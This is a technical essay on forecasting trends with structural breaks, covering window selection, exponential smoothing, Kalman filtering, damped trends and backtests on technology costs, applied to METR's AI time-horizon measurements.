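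When the date of the break is unknown, the best weights can be averaged over all possible dates. If the observations are numbered from 1 (oldest) to T (newest), observation t gets a weight roughly proportional to −log(1 − t/T), except that the newest gets the same weight as the one before it. With twelve observations, the newest gets 3.6 times the weight of the sixth and about 29 times the weight of the oldest. In the same simulations, these weights cut the error by 7% for the small shift and 34% for the large one. They reduce the error much less than using an estimated date does when the break is obvious, but they don't make the forecast worse when the break is hard to see.

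The method also did well on real data, though not in every period. Pesaran and colleagues forecast GDP growth in nine industrial economies from the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. For one-quarter-ahead forecasts between 1994 and 2009, these weights reduced the mean squared error by about 10% compared with weighting all the data equally, whereas using only data after an estimated break raised it by 11%. But in 2001–2006, the same weights made year-ahead forecasts 32% worse.

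### Averaging forecasts over many windows

When the date of the speedup is unknown, a simpler method is to average forecasts made from several windows of different lengths. The newest results appear in every window and the oldest only in the longest, so a result's influence declines gradually with age. Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, work out when averaging helps.

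We can apply the idea to the worked case by averaging the slopes from the four windows with equal weights. The table below gives root mean square slope errors for breaks of different ages.

| Method | No break | Break 24 months ago | Break 12 months ago | Break 6 months ago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-month window | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.071 |
| 16-month window | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.038 | 0.078 |
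| 24-month window | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.057 | 0.090 |
| 60-month window | 0.005 | 0.069 | 0.095 | 0.104 |
| Average of the four | 0.021 | 0.027 | 0.047 | 0.082 |

The average is never the best or the worst method, so it limits the risk for a forecaster who can't tell which column applies. Averaging makes the choice of memory length matter less, but the choice of windows still affects the forecast. Adding more long windows would help if there had been no break and hurt if there had been a recent one.

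Pesaran and Pick calculate the exact gains from averaging forecasts over every window of at least five observations, for a series of 100 observations whose mean shifts before the last ten. Compared with using all the data, averaging raises the mean squared error by 0.008 times the noise variance when there is no break, so averaging needlessly does little harm. It lowers the error by 0.043 for a shift of 0.4 standard deviations and by 0.309 for a shift of one. Compared with estimating the break date and dropping everything earlier, averaging lowers the error by 0.162 for the shift of 0.4 but raises it by 0.242 for the shift of one, because a break that large is easy enough to date that the forecaster should use the date.

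Their test on real data used weekly returns on futures for 20 stock indexes. Averaging gave a root mean square error 3.2% lower than forecasting only from data after an estimated break, and was significantly more accurate for 40% of the indexes. But a single window of 85 weeks had almost exactly the same error as averaging, and using all the data was 3.0% better than estimating breaks. Almost all of the gain therefore came from not trying to date breaks in very noisy data.

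### Letting past errors choose the window

To choose a window by cross-validation, the forecaster holds back the most recent observations, forecasts them from windows with different start dates, and keeps the start date with the smallest errors. In simulations by Pesaran and Timmermann, this method raised mean squared error by about 3% when there was no break and often did well when there was one.

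Cross-validation did less well when the break was recent. With 100 observations and a large break after the 75th, it cut the error by 44% compared with using all the data, while estimating the break date and dropping earlier data cut it by 60%. Pesaran and Timmermann had held back the last 25 observations to score the windows, and those were the only observations from after the break. So no candidate window could start as late as the break, and the chosen window averaged 45 observations instead of 25. A forecaster of AI progress who holds back the past year's models to test windows would have the same problem with any acceleration that began during that year.

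Giraitis, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Adaptive forecasting in the presence of recent and ongoing structural change*, use past forecast errors to decide how quickly the weight of old data should decline. Exponential weights are one way to apply such a decline. Their approach assumes that change may still be under way, and the forecaster doesn't need to know what form it takes. Giraitis and colleagues report that the approach performed well on 191 British and American macroeconomic series.

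If growth speeds up gradually, there is no break date to find. Suppose the slope in the worked case had risen steadily over the past two years, from one doubling every seven months to one every four. A straight-line fit estimates the growth rate at the middle of its window, so its bias is half the window's length times the monthly rise in the slope. The best window is again 16 months, with an error of 0.048.

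*Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters* (Inoue, Jin and Rossi, 2014) studies gradual change in general. Its procedure first tests whether the relationship has changed, and uses all the data if the test finds no change. Otherwise it estimates the current relationship with a regression that allows for drift, then picks the window whose ordinary estimate gives the forecast closest to that regression's. The paper proves that the best number of observations to keep grows as T^(2/3), where T is the number available. With eight times as many observations over the same period, the window should hold four times as many and cover half as much time.

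They compared the procedure with a fixed window of 40 quarters, using American data from 1984 to 2014. Where it improved forecasts of output growth, it generally reduced the root mean square error by 1.3% to 7.7%. It hardly improved short-horizon inflation forecasts, probably because the relationships there were more stable. It also did worse during the 2007–2009 recession, when a single extreme observation may have distorted its results.

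### Where AI series break the assumptions

These methods were built for economic data, and the most basic difference from AI benchmark data is the number of observations. The simulations use between 50 and 200, while METR's series had 14 models in January 2026. Inoue and colleagues never consider a window of fewer than 20 observations. Pesaran and Timmermann recommend at least two or three observations for each number being estimated, so estimating a level and a slope takes four to six models. If the forecaster also holds back a quarter of the series for cross-validation, they have only three or four models for scoring the windows, and one lucky measurement could determine which window scores best.

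The formulas also don't apply directly to a time trend. The simple expressions for the best window and weights assume that the explanatory variables vary around a stable average, but a calendar date only increases. This is why the worked case needs its own calculation. For the slope of a time trend, the same balance of bias and noise gives T^(4/5) instead of T^(2/3). The forecaster could avoid the problem by treating each change between neighbouring models as one observation of growth, but the errors would then no longer be independent. If METR overestimates one model, the change leading up to it is too high and the next one is too low.

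Errors in AI series can also be related because models are tested on the same tasks. METR suspects that its length estimates for the longest tasks are too high. If so, the newest models' horizons are all too long, which can look like a break in the trend. More results from the same period wouldn't fix that, because they would come from the same tasks. Older results would dilute the error, which is a reason to keep more of them than the formula gives.

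Uneven release dates are easier to handle because the forecaster can put the actual dates into Σ(tᵢ − t̄)². Five models measured in the same month reduce the noise at that date but don't lengthen the window, so they add less information about the slope than five spread over a year.

The hardest assumption to defend is that the trend won't change again before the forecast date. Pesaran and Timmermann, Pesaran and Pick, and Pesaran and colleagues all derive their results for the next observation and assume no new break before it. Forecasts of AI progress often cover several years and dozens of new models. Pesaran and Timmermann note that when a series has had several breaks, early data are less useful if the changes keep going in one direction and more useful if the series tends to return to earlier values. If the recent acceleration came mostly from a one-off gain, such as the arrival of reasoning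 models, growth may fall back towards its earlier rate, and results from before 2024 would then be a better guide to 2028 than a 16-month window. If AI is itself speeding up AI research, growth may keep accelerating, and even the shortest window in the table would underestimate it.

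## How does exponential smoothing follow a trend, and does it suit benchmark scores?

Averaging over several windows lets old results fade gradually, but the forecaster has to refit every window when a new result arrives. Exponential smoothing produces a similar fade using only the previous estimate and the newest result. Robert Brown devised it in 1944 to help the US Navy track submarines. The Navy later used it to forecast demand for spare parts because it needed less stored data than moving averages (Gardner, 2005, *Exponential smoothing*).

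Forecasters of AI progress rarely seem to use exponential smoothing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes how Epoch AI and METR track trends in computing power and capabilities and extrapolate them. Ho and colleagues extend a straight line through the models that were state of the art at release. The line rises 0.55 units a year on their capability scale, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, so it rises about 1.65 units over three years. They warn that the trend may already have changed.

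### Following a level

Simple exponential smoothing applies the rule to the level alone:

new level = old level + α × (new result − old level)

Applying the rule repeatedly gives a weight of α(1 − α)^k to a result with k newer results, where α is the smoothing constant. With α = 0.3, the newest result has a weight of 0.3, the one before it 0.21, and the one before that 0.147. The average age of the data, counted in results, is (1 − α)/α, or 2.3. The half-life, the number of results over which the weight halves, is ln(0.5)/ln(1 − α), or about 1.9. With α = 0.1, the average age is 9 results and the half-life is 6.6.

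Measuring a result's age by the number of newer results causes problems when results arrive in clusters, as five of METR's did in February 2026. With α = 0.3, those five would leave all older results with only 17% of the total weight, even though hardly any time had passed. Gardner describes a fix by Wright, whose formulas base the weights on how long ago each result arrived and adjust them after a gap.

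Simple smoothing also lags behind a trend. Suppose a horizon doubles every four months and a new result arrives every two months, so each result is half a doubling higher than the last. With α = 0.3, the results behind the estimated level are on average 2.3 steps old, so the level is 1.17 doublings too low, at less than half the true horizon. The forecast is also flat, so it falls behind by another six doublings over the next two years. A larger α reduces the lag in the level but makes it noisier, and the forecast is still flat.

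### Adding a slope

Charles Holt solved this in the 1950s by smoothing the slope as well as the level:

level = α × new result + (1 − α) × (old level + old slope)

slope = γ × (new level − old level) + (1 − γ) × old slope

forecast m steps ahead = level + m × slope

The second constant, γ, sets how quickly the slope responds. Once the slope estimate has settled, Holt's method follows a steady trend without lag. But if growth is speeding up, the estimated slope lags, just as the level does in simple smoothing, because it averages past growth. With γ = 0.2 and a result every two months, that growth is about eight months old on average. If the true doubling time had fallen steadily from seven months to four over two years, Holt's method would now estimate it at nearly five.

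Holt's method adds its slope to the forecast at each step. Applied to a horizon in minutes, it would forecast the same number of extra minutes every month, and if growth were exponential, those forecasts would soon be too low. On a log scale, the same method forecasts a steady doubling time. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, found that logs help with economic data too. Using them in a standard method called Theta cut its average error on the yearly series of an earlier competition from 16.7% to 16.0%.

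Raw benchmark scores need a different conversion, since they can't exceed 100%. A model series that scored 40%, 60% and 80% would reach 120% two steps later if the trend continued. The forecaster can smooth the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which have no ceiling. Extending the trend in log-odds gives about 91% for the next score. A forecaster can smooth the Epoch Capabilities Index directly, because it already makes a similar conversion by fitting an S-curve to each benchmark.

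Brown's version has only one constant, a discount factor β. It fits a straight line by least squares, multiplying the weight of each result by β for every step of age. In a long series, this matches Holt's method with a level constant of 1 − β² and a slope constant of (1 − β)/(1 + β). If weights halve every six months and results arrive every two months, β is 0.79, the level constant is 0.37 and the slope constant is 0.12.

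A six-month half-life is a longer memory than it sounds. The half-life applies to the results, but the slope depends on the growth between them, and a fitted line gives the newest growth little weight. With these settings, growth from about eight months ago counts twice as much as growth in the last two months. In the earlier worked case, where growth sped up a year ago, this half-life gives a typical slope error of 0.062 doublings per month, slightly worse than the 24-month window's 0.057. The best half-life, 3.4 months, would reduce the error to 0.042, which is better than starting a window at the break (0.047) but worse than the best window (0.038).

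### Which constant is right?

The best constant depends on how fast the underlying quantity really moves compared with the noise in measuring it. Gardner traces this result for simple smoothing to a 1960 paper by John Muth. In Muth's model, the true level takes a random step each period, and each measurement adds separate noise. Simple smoothing then gives the best possible forecast. If q is the variance of the steps divided by the variance of the noise,

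α = (√(q² + 4q) − q) / 2

When the steps are as large as the noise, q is 1 and α should be 0.62. When they are a tenth as large, q is 0.01 and α should be about 0.1.

Benchmark series need a model with a slope that can change. The local linear trend model adds one:

result = level + measurement noise

level = previous level + previous slope

slope = previous slope + random drift

Holt's method gives the best forecasts for this model once it has run long enough. The best constants satisfy γ = α/(2 − α), and α rises with the ratio of the drift to the noise. Suppose measurements arrive every two months with noise of half a doubling. Suppose also that the growth rate typically drifts over a year by the difference between a seven-month and a four-month doubling time. The best constants are then α = 0.45 for the level and γ = 0.29 for the slope. With twice the noise, or half the drift, they fall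 to 0.34 and 0.21.

A slope constant of 0.8 would be right in this model only if the growth rate typically changed by about 1.3 doublings per month within a year. Nothing in METR's data suggests changes that large. Sudden jumps in the level, perhaps from a new training method, would be a reason to raise the level constant but lower the slope constant, because a surprising result would then more often reflect a one-off gain.

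### Uneven dates and error bars

Holt's method applies the same constants to every result, but METR's results come at uneven intervals and some have much wider error bars than others. The Kalman filter accounts for both by calculating a new weight for each result. It tracks the level, the slope and the uncertainty in each, and updates them whenever a new observation arrives. *Review of Time Series Forecasting Methods and Their Applications to Particle Accelerators* (2022) calls this a "state-space" update.

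The filter first extends the trend to the date of the new result. The prediction becomes less certain as the gap gets longer, partly because the slope may have drifted. *AI-Aided Kalman Filters* (2024) calls such drift process noise, to distinguish it from measurement noise. The filter then moves the level towards the new result by a fraction

K = P / (P + R)

where P is the variance of the predicted level and R is the variance of the new measurement. It moves the slope by C/(P + R) times the same gap, where C is the covariance between the errors in the predicted level and slope. A long wait raises P and C, so the new result counts for more. A wide error bar raises R, so it counts for less. If the dates are evenly spaced and the error bars equal, the weights settle down to constants and the filter becomes ordinary smoothing.

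In engineering, filtering means estimating the present from the results so far, while smoothing means re-estimating the whole past using later results as well. Exponential smoothing is filtering in this sense. The difference matters for backtests, because a chart of past growth rates that uses later results will look steadier than any chart a forecaster could have drawn at the time.

### Four METR results

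METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives time horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), 121 for OpenAI's o3 (April), 214 for GPT-5 (August) and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5 (November). From each model to the next, the doubling time was 1.7 months, then 4.5, then 6.2. Someone who looked only at the two newest results would have seen very fast growth in April and a sharp slowdown by November.

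The table compares four ways of estimating the slope from these results. Each cell gives the doubling time and the date when the horizon would reach 167 hours. Both Holt rows start in February 2025 with a doubling time of 212 days, the figure Kwa and colleagues published the following month. Both rows use the newest measurement as the level (α = 1) to isolate the effect of the slope constant, and use growth per month to allow for the uneven gaps.

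| Method | After o3 | After GPT-5 | After Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest two results only | 1.7 months, March 2026 | 4.5 months, September 2027 | 6.2 months, June 2028 |
| Holt, slope constant 0.8 | 2.0 months, April 2026 | 3.6 months, April 2027 | 5.4 months, February 2028 |
| Holt, slope constant 0.2 | 4.2 months, July 2027 | 4.3 months, August 2027 | 4.6 months, October 2027 |
| Kalman filter | 5.5 months, May 2028 | 4.5 months, October 2027 | 4.5 months, October 2027 |

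Between April and November, the forecast date moves by 22 months with the high constant and by three months with the low one. The high constant's first forecast was also badly wrong, since METR's estimate for Mythos Preview in April 2026 was at least 16 hours, far from 167 hours.

The jump from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 causes most of the trouble. The two models came out only 51 days apart, so a modest error in either horizon can substantially change the estimated growth rate between them. If each measurement has a standard error of half a doubling, the rate of 0.60 doublings per month has a standard error of 0.42, compared with 0.19 for the rate over the 113 days from o3 to GPT-5. Holt's method with a fixed slope constant gives both rates the same weight when they arrive.

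The Kalman filter adjusts how much each result changes the slope, based on the result's measurement noise and the time since the previous result. For the run in the table, METR's 95% intervals set the measurement noise, which ranges from 0.37 doublings for o3 to 0.54 for Opus 4.5. The starting slope is again one doubling in 212 days, with a standard error of 0.1 doublings per month, and the model lets the slope drift by about 0.1 doublings per month over a year. A result one doubling above the prediction would have raised the slope by 0.05 doublings per month when o3 arrived and by 0.09 when GPT-5 did. GPT-5's wider error bar reduced its influence, but the longer gap before it increased its influence by more.

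After Opus 4.5, the filter's slope was 0.22 doublings per month with a standard error of 0.08. One standard error either way gives a doubling time of 3.3 to 7.1 months. This range probably overstates the uncertainty, because it ignores the errors that METR's models share. Even so, the steady October 2027 forecast in the last row shouldn't reassure anyone much. The filter adjusts its estimate only a little after each result, which keeps the forecast steady even though four results don't determine it precisely.

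### What the starting value does

With a low slope constant, the forecast depends heavily on the starting slope. After three updates, the starting slope still has 51% of the weight with γ = 0.2 (0.8³), compared with less than 1% with γ = 0.8. If the low-constant run had started from Kwa and colleagues' three-month doubling time for the 2024 models instead of 212 days, its doubling time after Opus 4.5 would have been 3.2 months instead of 4.6, and the forecast would have moved from October 2027 to March 2027.

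So with a series this short, the forecaster can't avoid choosing a memory length by picking a low constant. The starting slope is estimated from older data, and someone had to decide how far back those data should go.

The usual advice is to estimate the smoothing constants from the data. Gardner sees no excuse for picking them arbitrarily when software can search for the values that would have made the smallest one-step forecast errors. That works for a long series of monthly sales, but METR's 1.1 series has only 11 record-setting models. Holt's method needs four numbers: two smoothing constants, a starting level and a starting slope. That leaves fewer than three results for each number, and damping the trend would add a fifth number.

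The four results above show why it is hard to choose a slope constant from the data. With a starting slope of 212 days, any constant from 0 to 0.3 predicts GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 to within 0.37 doublings. Noise alone would typically make two measurements differ by 0.7 doublings, so all these constants fit more closely than we would expect. But a constant of 0 gives a forecast of October 2028 for 167 hours, while a constant of 0.3 gives September 2027. We can use the data to rule out very high constants, but not to choose between these two forecasts, which are thirteen months apart.

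In much larger collections of data, the best fit also depends on how the starting values are set. Gardner and McKenzie (2009), in *Why the damped trend works*, fitted smoothing with a damped trend to the 3,003 series of the M3 forecasting competition. They set the starting values in two common ways, by fitting a line to either the first five observations or all the observations used for fitting. The best fit kept a fixed drift instead of updating the slope in 38% of the series when the line used five observations and in 53% when it used all of them. Among yearly series, Holt's undamped method fit best in 17% with five observations and 3% with all of them.

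Average forecast errors hardly changed, at 13.5% and 13.8%. The fitted constants are therefore a poor guide to how a series behaves, even when the forecasts are about equally good. The similar errors are somewhat reassuring for short-range forecasts, but less so for AI, where small differences in slope compound over several years.

### Should the trend fade?

Holt's method assumes that the current slope will last forever. In inventory work this often gave forecasts that were much too high. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, therefore multiplied the slope by a damping factor φ at every step, both when updating the estimates and when forecasting:

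forecast m steps ahead = level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^m) × slope

With φ = 1 this is Holt's method, and with φ = 0 it is simple smoothing. In between, the forecast levels off towards level + slope × φ/(1 − φ). *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend* (Gardner, 2015) explains that φ/(1 − φ) is also the average number of periods a trend lasts before it changes. With φ = 0.9 that average is nine periods, so the total growth in the forecast approaches nine periods' worth at the current rate, however far ahead it extends.

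Gardner and McKenzie tested damping on 1,001 business, economic and demographic series. The average error was 16.2% with damping and 18.1% without it. The difference was small one step ahead (8.3% and 8.7%) but larger at 18 steps (21.7% and 24.8%). Damping helps most at long range because an overestimated slope adds more error the further ahead the forecast goes.

In the M3 competition, the damped trend had an average error of 13.6%, and Gardner notes that the Theta method was more accurate. Theta turned out to be simple smoothing plus half the slope of a straight line through the data, so it also reduced the trend. The M4 competition tested methods on 100,000 series, and Castle and colleagues put "dampen trends/growth rates" first among the principles they drew from their work on it. Their own forecast was an average of methods, and including one that halves the trend reduced its error on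 yearly series from 13.9% to 13.5%. The winning method, described in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks* (Smyl, 2020), combined smoothing with a neural network.

These averages mostly come from series with weak or erratic trends. Castle and colleagues reproduced the main features of M4's yearly data by simulating growth of about 3% a year with typical yearly shocks of 6%. METR's horizons double several times a year, with measurement noise of about half a doubling. The horizons look more like the strongly trending yearly series in Gardner and McKenzie's test, where the fitted method damped only about 20% of the trends and did no better than Holt's method. Another method they tested damped every trend, and its long-range forecasts fell well below the series that kept growing.

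Damping can drastically change AI forecasts. Consider a forecast with two-month steps that uses Opus 4.5's 320 minutes as the level and METR's 130.8 days since 2023 as the doubling time. A damping factor of 0.9 caps the horizon at about 97 hours, so it never reaches 167 hours. With the 88.6-day doubling time since 2024, the cap is about 390 hours, and the horizon reaches 167 hours in June 2028 instead of February 2027 without damping. We can't tell from the four results whether the factor should be 0.9 or 1, which means no damping.

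Some damping may be justified. Gardner quotes the business researcher Steven Schnaars, who found that accelerating trends had led to the largest errors in thirty years of forecasts for new technologies and markets. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *METR Time Horizons*, argued that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, took up a sizable share of computing budgets.

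The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues' doubling time of 3.6 months is equivalent to almost exactly tenfold growth a year. Cotra's January forecast leaned towards the slower long-run trend, and within two months it felt too low to her. A forecaster who damped the trend heavily at the start of 2026 would have done worse than one who didn't, though neither case proves that growth will last.

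Under the LessWrong argument, growth returns to its earlier rate, whereas standard damping assumes it eventually stops. A forecaster can model that return by damping only the difference between the current slope and the long-run slope. Starting from Opus 4.5, with a current doubling time of 88.6 days, a long-run one of 196.5 days and the same damping factor of 0.9, the horizon reaches 167 hours in June 2027. That is four months later than with no damping and a year earlier than with damping towards zero.

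Gardner is sceptical of fading a recent trend into a long-run one. He knows of no evidence that it improves forecasts, and he notes that a lasting change at first looks like a short-term departure. He gives the example of a product whose sales growth is ending, where returning to the long-run trend would make the forecast too high. With AI the forecast could instead be too low, because the long-run trend would understate growth if the recent speed-up lasts.

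## What does the record of other technologies show?

Eleven record-setting models are too few to show whether a long or a short memory forecasts better. Other technologies have records that go back decades, and researchers have run thousands of backtests on them. Most of the data are costs, such as the price of a transistor, a watt of solar capacity or an industrial chemical. A cost that falls by the same percentage every year changes exponentially, like a horizon with a steady doubling time, so the forecaster faces the same choices about how far back to look and where to start the forecast.

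### Backtests on 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected yearly costs, adjusted for inflation, for 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. They compared six proposed laws of progress. The two best known are

Moore's law: log(cost) = a − b × date

Wright's law: log(cost) = a − w × log(total units produced so far)

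Moore's original law was about the number of transistors on a chip, and this version extends it to any cost that falls exponentially. Under Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 study of aircraft, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The other four laws use annual production, use cumulative production with a one-year lag, or combine two of the simpler laws.

For each past year, Nagy and colleagues fitted every law by least squares to all the earlier data and then forecast the later years. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind but slightly further back at long horizons. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. One of the combined laws, which used both the date and cumulative production, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Adding a parameter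 to bend an AI trend could likewise improve the fit to past data but make the forecasts worse.

Moore's and Wright's laws performed alike because production tends to grow exponentially. If cumulative production rises by a steady percentage each year, Wright's law, which is based on cumulative production, gives the same forecast as Moore's law, which is based on the date. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested this on 51 technologies. They gave Wright's law the true later production figures, which a real forecaster wouldn't have, and its errors were still only slightly smaller than those of Moore's law. Cumulative totals smooth out the ups and downs of production. By their formula, if production grows about 10% a year with yearly swings of 10 percentage points, the growth of the cumulative total swings by only about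 2 points.

The same reasoning applies to forecasting AI progress from the computing power used to train models instead of from their release dates. The two forecasts will barely differ while computing power grows steadily. They will diverge when its growth changes, and the forecaster will then have to forecast computing power too.

### Do shocks fade or last?

Suppose a technology's cost comes in 20% below its trend this year. One possibility is that the cost varies around a fixed line:

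log(cost this year) = a + b × date + error

If the errors are independent, this year's good luck implies nothing about next year, and the forecast goes straight back to the line. Statisticians call such a series trend-stationary. The other possibility is a random walk with drift:

log(cost this year) = log(cost last year) + μ + shock

Here μ, the drift, is the average yearly change. Next year's cost starts from this year's, so the 20% gain is permanent. Between these two cases, a deviation from trend can fade gradually. If a fraction φ of it remains after each year, φ = 0 gives the fixed line with independent errors, and φ = 1 gives the random walk, which has what statisticians call a unit root.

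The usual test for a unit root, the Dickey–Fuller test, checks whether deviations from trend tend to shrink. It regresses each year's change on the previous year's deviation, and a clearly negative coefficient means that the series tends to return to its trend. The test assumes a unit root until the data show otherwise, so it may fail to reject one in a short series simply because there is too little data. With φ = 0.8, a deviation halves in about three years, which is fast enough to matter for a long-range forecast. Yet the test needs around a hundred yearly observations for an even chance of detecting this, according to a rough large-sample calculation. A break in the trend makes the test even less reliable, because a series that returns to a shifted trend line looks much like one whose shocks never fade.

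The series in Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) were often only 15 or 20 years long, and they judged most of them much too short for unit-root tests to be effective. Lafond and colleagues ran such tests and generally found no sign that costs return to a fixed experience curve, but they put little weight on the result for the same reason.

Forecast accuracy is a more practical guide. Farmer and Lafond report that the random walk gave better forecasts on average than a fitted trend line, especially at short horizons. *Unit roots in the Nelson-Plosser data* (1996) compares the two kinds of model on 14 yearly American economic series and similarly finds that the one with a unit root usually forecasts better, over a range of sample sizes and horizons. But Diebold and Kilian (2000), in *Unit Root Tests Are Useful for Selecting Forecasting Models*, show that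 testing for a unit root before choosing a model routinely gives better forecasts than always assuming one. With only 11 AI models, though, the test has little data.

A forecast should start from the trend line if progress follows a fixed line, and from the last data point if it follows a random walk. If 80% of any deviation from the line carries over each year (φ = 0.8), the forecast should keep 64% of the latest deviation two years ahead and only 11% ten years ahead, so the choice of starting point matters most for near forecasts.

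The other is the slope. In a random walk each year's change is an equally good observation of the drift, so the estimate is their plain average. All the intermediate values cancel, which leaves

drift = (last value − first value) / number of years

A least-squares line instead gives most weight to growth in the middle of the window. So two forecasters can use the same data and memory length and still disagree about the current rate of progress.

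For solar power, the fitted line and the last data point were far apart. Nagy and colleagues' solar series ended in 2009, after material shortages and other effects had pushed costs up for several years. They forecast from the fitted line, so their forecast dropped sharply in its first year. They noted that industry experts expected the high costs to be short-lived, and the cost of solar systems fell by about 15% a year from 2010 to 2020. Here the line was a better guide than the last point, but across many technologies the last point did better.

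### What a longer memory gains

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They treated each log cost as a random walk and worked out how wrong a forecast should be. If the drift comes from the last m yearly changes and the forecast looks τ years ahead,

error variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks.

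The first term, τ, comes from future shocks. Each year adds one with variance K², which more past data can't reduce. The second term comes from error in the estimated drift. Averaging m changes gives an estimate with variance K²/m, and the forecast multiplies that estimate by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ².

The table applies the formula to a five-year forecast. The last column gives the error at one standard deviation, using their estimate of K = 0.15 for solar panels.

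| Memory | Future shocks | Drift error | Total, in units of K² | Typical error for solar panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 | 5 | 10 | factor of 1.6 |
| 15 years | 5 | 1.7 | 6.7 | factor of 1.5 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 0 | 5 | factor of 1.4 |

Tripling the memory cuts the error variance by a third and the typical error by 18%. The gain is larger for distant forecasts. At 20 years ahead, the total error variance is 100 with five years of data and 47 with fifteen. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon equals the memory length, and at longer horizons most of the error comes from the drift.

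A longer memory helps much less here than in the earlier worked case, where the variance of the estimated slope fell with roughly the cube of the window's length. That case assumed a fixed trend and independent measurement errors. In a random walk, each shock shifts the trend permanently, so doubling the window only halves the variance of the estimated drift. A forecaster who mistakes these lasting shocks for measurement error will therefore be much too confident in the slope.

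A short memory also gives a poor estimate of K. With only five yearly changes, a forecaster will often see a calm period and conclude that the technology is steadier than it is. Measured against the forecaster's own estimate of the noise, the expected squared error grows by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 for five years and 1.17 for fifteen, bringing the totals to 20 and 7.8. Much of the benefit of a longer memory is therefore a better estimate of how wrong the forecast might be.

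### Did the errors match the theory?

To get as many forecasts as possible, Farmer and Lafond used just five yearly changes for each one. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. They divided each error by the estimated noise of its technology so that they could pool errors from different technologies, such as beer and computer memory. They then compared the pooled errors with the formula.

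Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond attribute the difference to autocorrelation, meaning that a good year tends to precede another good year. In their extended model a fraction θ of each year's shock arrives again the year after:

yearly change = μ + shock + θ × last year's shock

With θ = 0.63, a shock that lowers the cost by 10% in one year lowers it by about another 6% in the next. When the memory and horizon are both long, this carryover multiplies the error variance by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), or 1.9. In the five-year example, their full formula raises the total variance from 10 to 16.3 with five years of data and from 6.7 to 11.4 with fifteen. Using fifteen years of data instead of five still reduces the variance by about 30%.

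This version matched the pooled errors at nearly every horizon. When they simulated data from the model, between 16% and 21% of the simulated sets were further from the predicted distribution than the real data were, depending on how they measured the distance, so a gap this large could easily arise by chance. But they had chosen θ = 0.63 to make the sizes of the errors match. Estimating θ directly from the individual series gave about 0.25, which was inconsistent with the pooled errors. The stronger evidence for the theory is that this single value of 0.63 worked across 20 horizons at once. It is unclear why the direct estimate is so much lower, though changes in the underlying growth rates could be part of the reason.

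Farmer and Lafond also varied the memory, m, which is their test most relevant to choosing a window. Errors fell steadily as m rose from 4 to 16, by about as much as they should if each technology had a constant drift. On average, old data helped. The series had breaks, but Farmer and Lafond conclude that these weren't large or common enough to ruin the forecasts. A long memory requires a long series, so the tests with 16 changes left out many of the technologies in the tests with 4. Fewer than a third of the technologies had enough data for a memory longer than 16 changes. Farmer and Lafond still extended the analysis to 35 changes, where only five technologies remained, and got similar results.

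*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) relies mainly on these same backtests but adds separate ones for solar power, wind, batteries and electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water. For solar power, wind and batteries, most later costs fell inside the 95% intervals. These forecasts were easier than real ones because they used actual later production, which would not have been known at the time.

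The study also covers 2,905 projections from expert energy-economy models of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the actual fall was 15% a year. Over ten years, costs would fall 23% at the average projected rate and 80% at the actual rate. Many of the models assumed minimum costs, which turned out to be too high, or limits on how fast a technology could spread. Extrapolating the long-term trend of roughly 10% a year would also have underestimated the fall, but by much less.

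### Two trends that broke

Since 1993 the TOP500 list has ranked the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. The speed of the last machine on the list grew by 90% a year between 1994 and 2008 and by about 55% a year after that, according to eWeek's *China's Tianhe-2 Still World's Fastest Supercomputer*. If the later rate held until 2018, speed would have grown by a factor of about 1.2 million over 25 years, which roughly agrees with the factor of 1.7 million in the figures from TOP500 (2018).

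Suppose the series followed those two rates exactly, and a forecaster in June 2013 wants to predict the speed of the 500th machine in June 2018. A line fitted to the last five years rises at the new rate of 55% a year and gives the right answer. A line fitted to all 20 years rises by 84% a year, even though a quarter of the data come from after the break. Applying that 84% growth to the last data point gives a forecast 2.3 times too high. Extending the fitted line itself gives a forecast about four times too high, because by 2013 the line is already well above the actual speeds.

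The long-memory forecaster had a plausible reason to discount the slowdown at first. According to The Next Platform, a computing news site, some people initially blamed the global recession, which would have made the slowdown temporary. But it outlasted the recession, and in June 2013 the combined speed of all 500 machines began to flatten too. Feldman (2017), in *TOP500 Meanderings*, suggests that chips were improving more slowly and that electricity costs and the power limits of data centres kept owners from adding more of them. Owners also kept their machines longer, and the average time on the list had tripled since 2008.

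The growth rate of single-processor speed rose once and then fell twice. Speed grew by about 25% a year until the mid-1980s, then by 52% a year until 2003 as designers found ways to run several instructions at once. It then grew by 23% a year until 2011 and by 12% a year until 2015. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains that faster clocks needed more power than chips could economically use. Chip makers didn't foresee the slowdown much earlier than anyone else. AnandTech recounts that Intel was talking about 10 GHz processors in 2002 and by early 2004 was promising chips with several cores instead.

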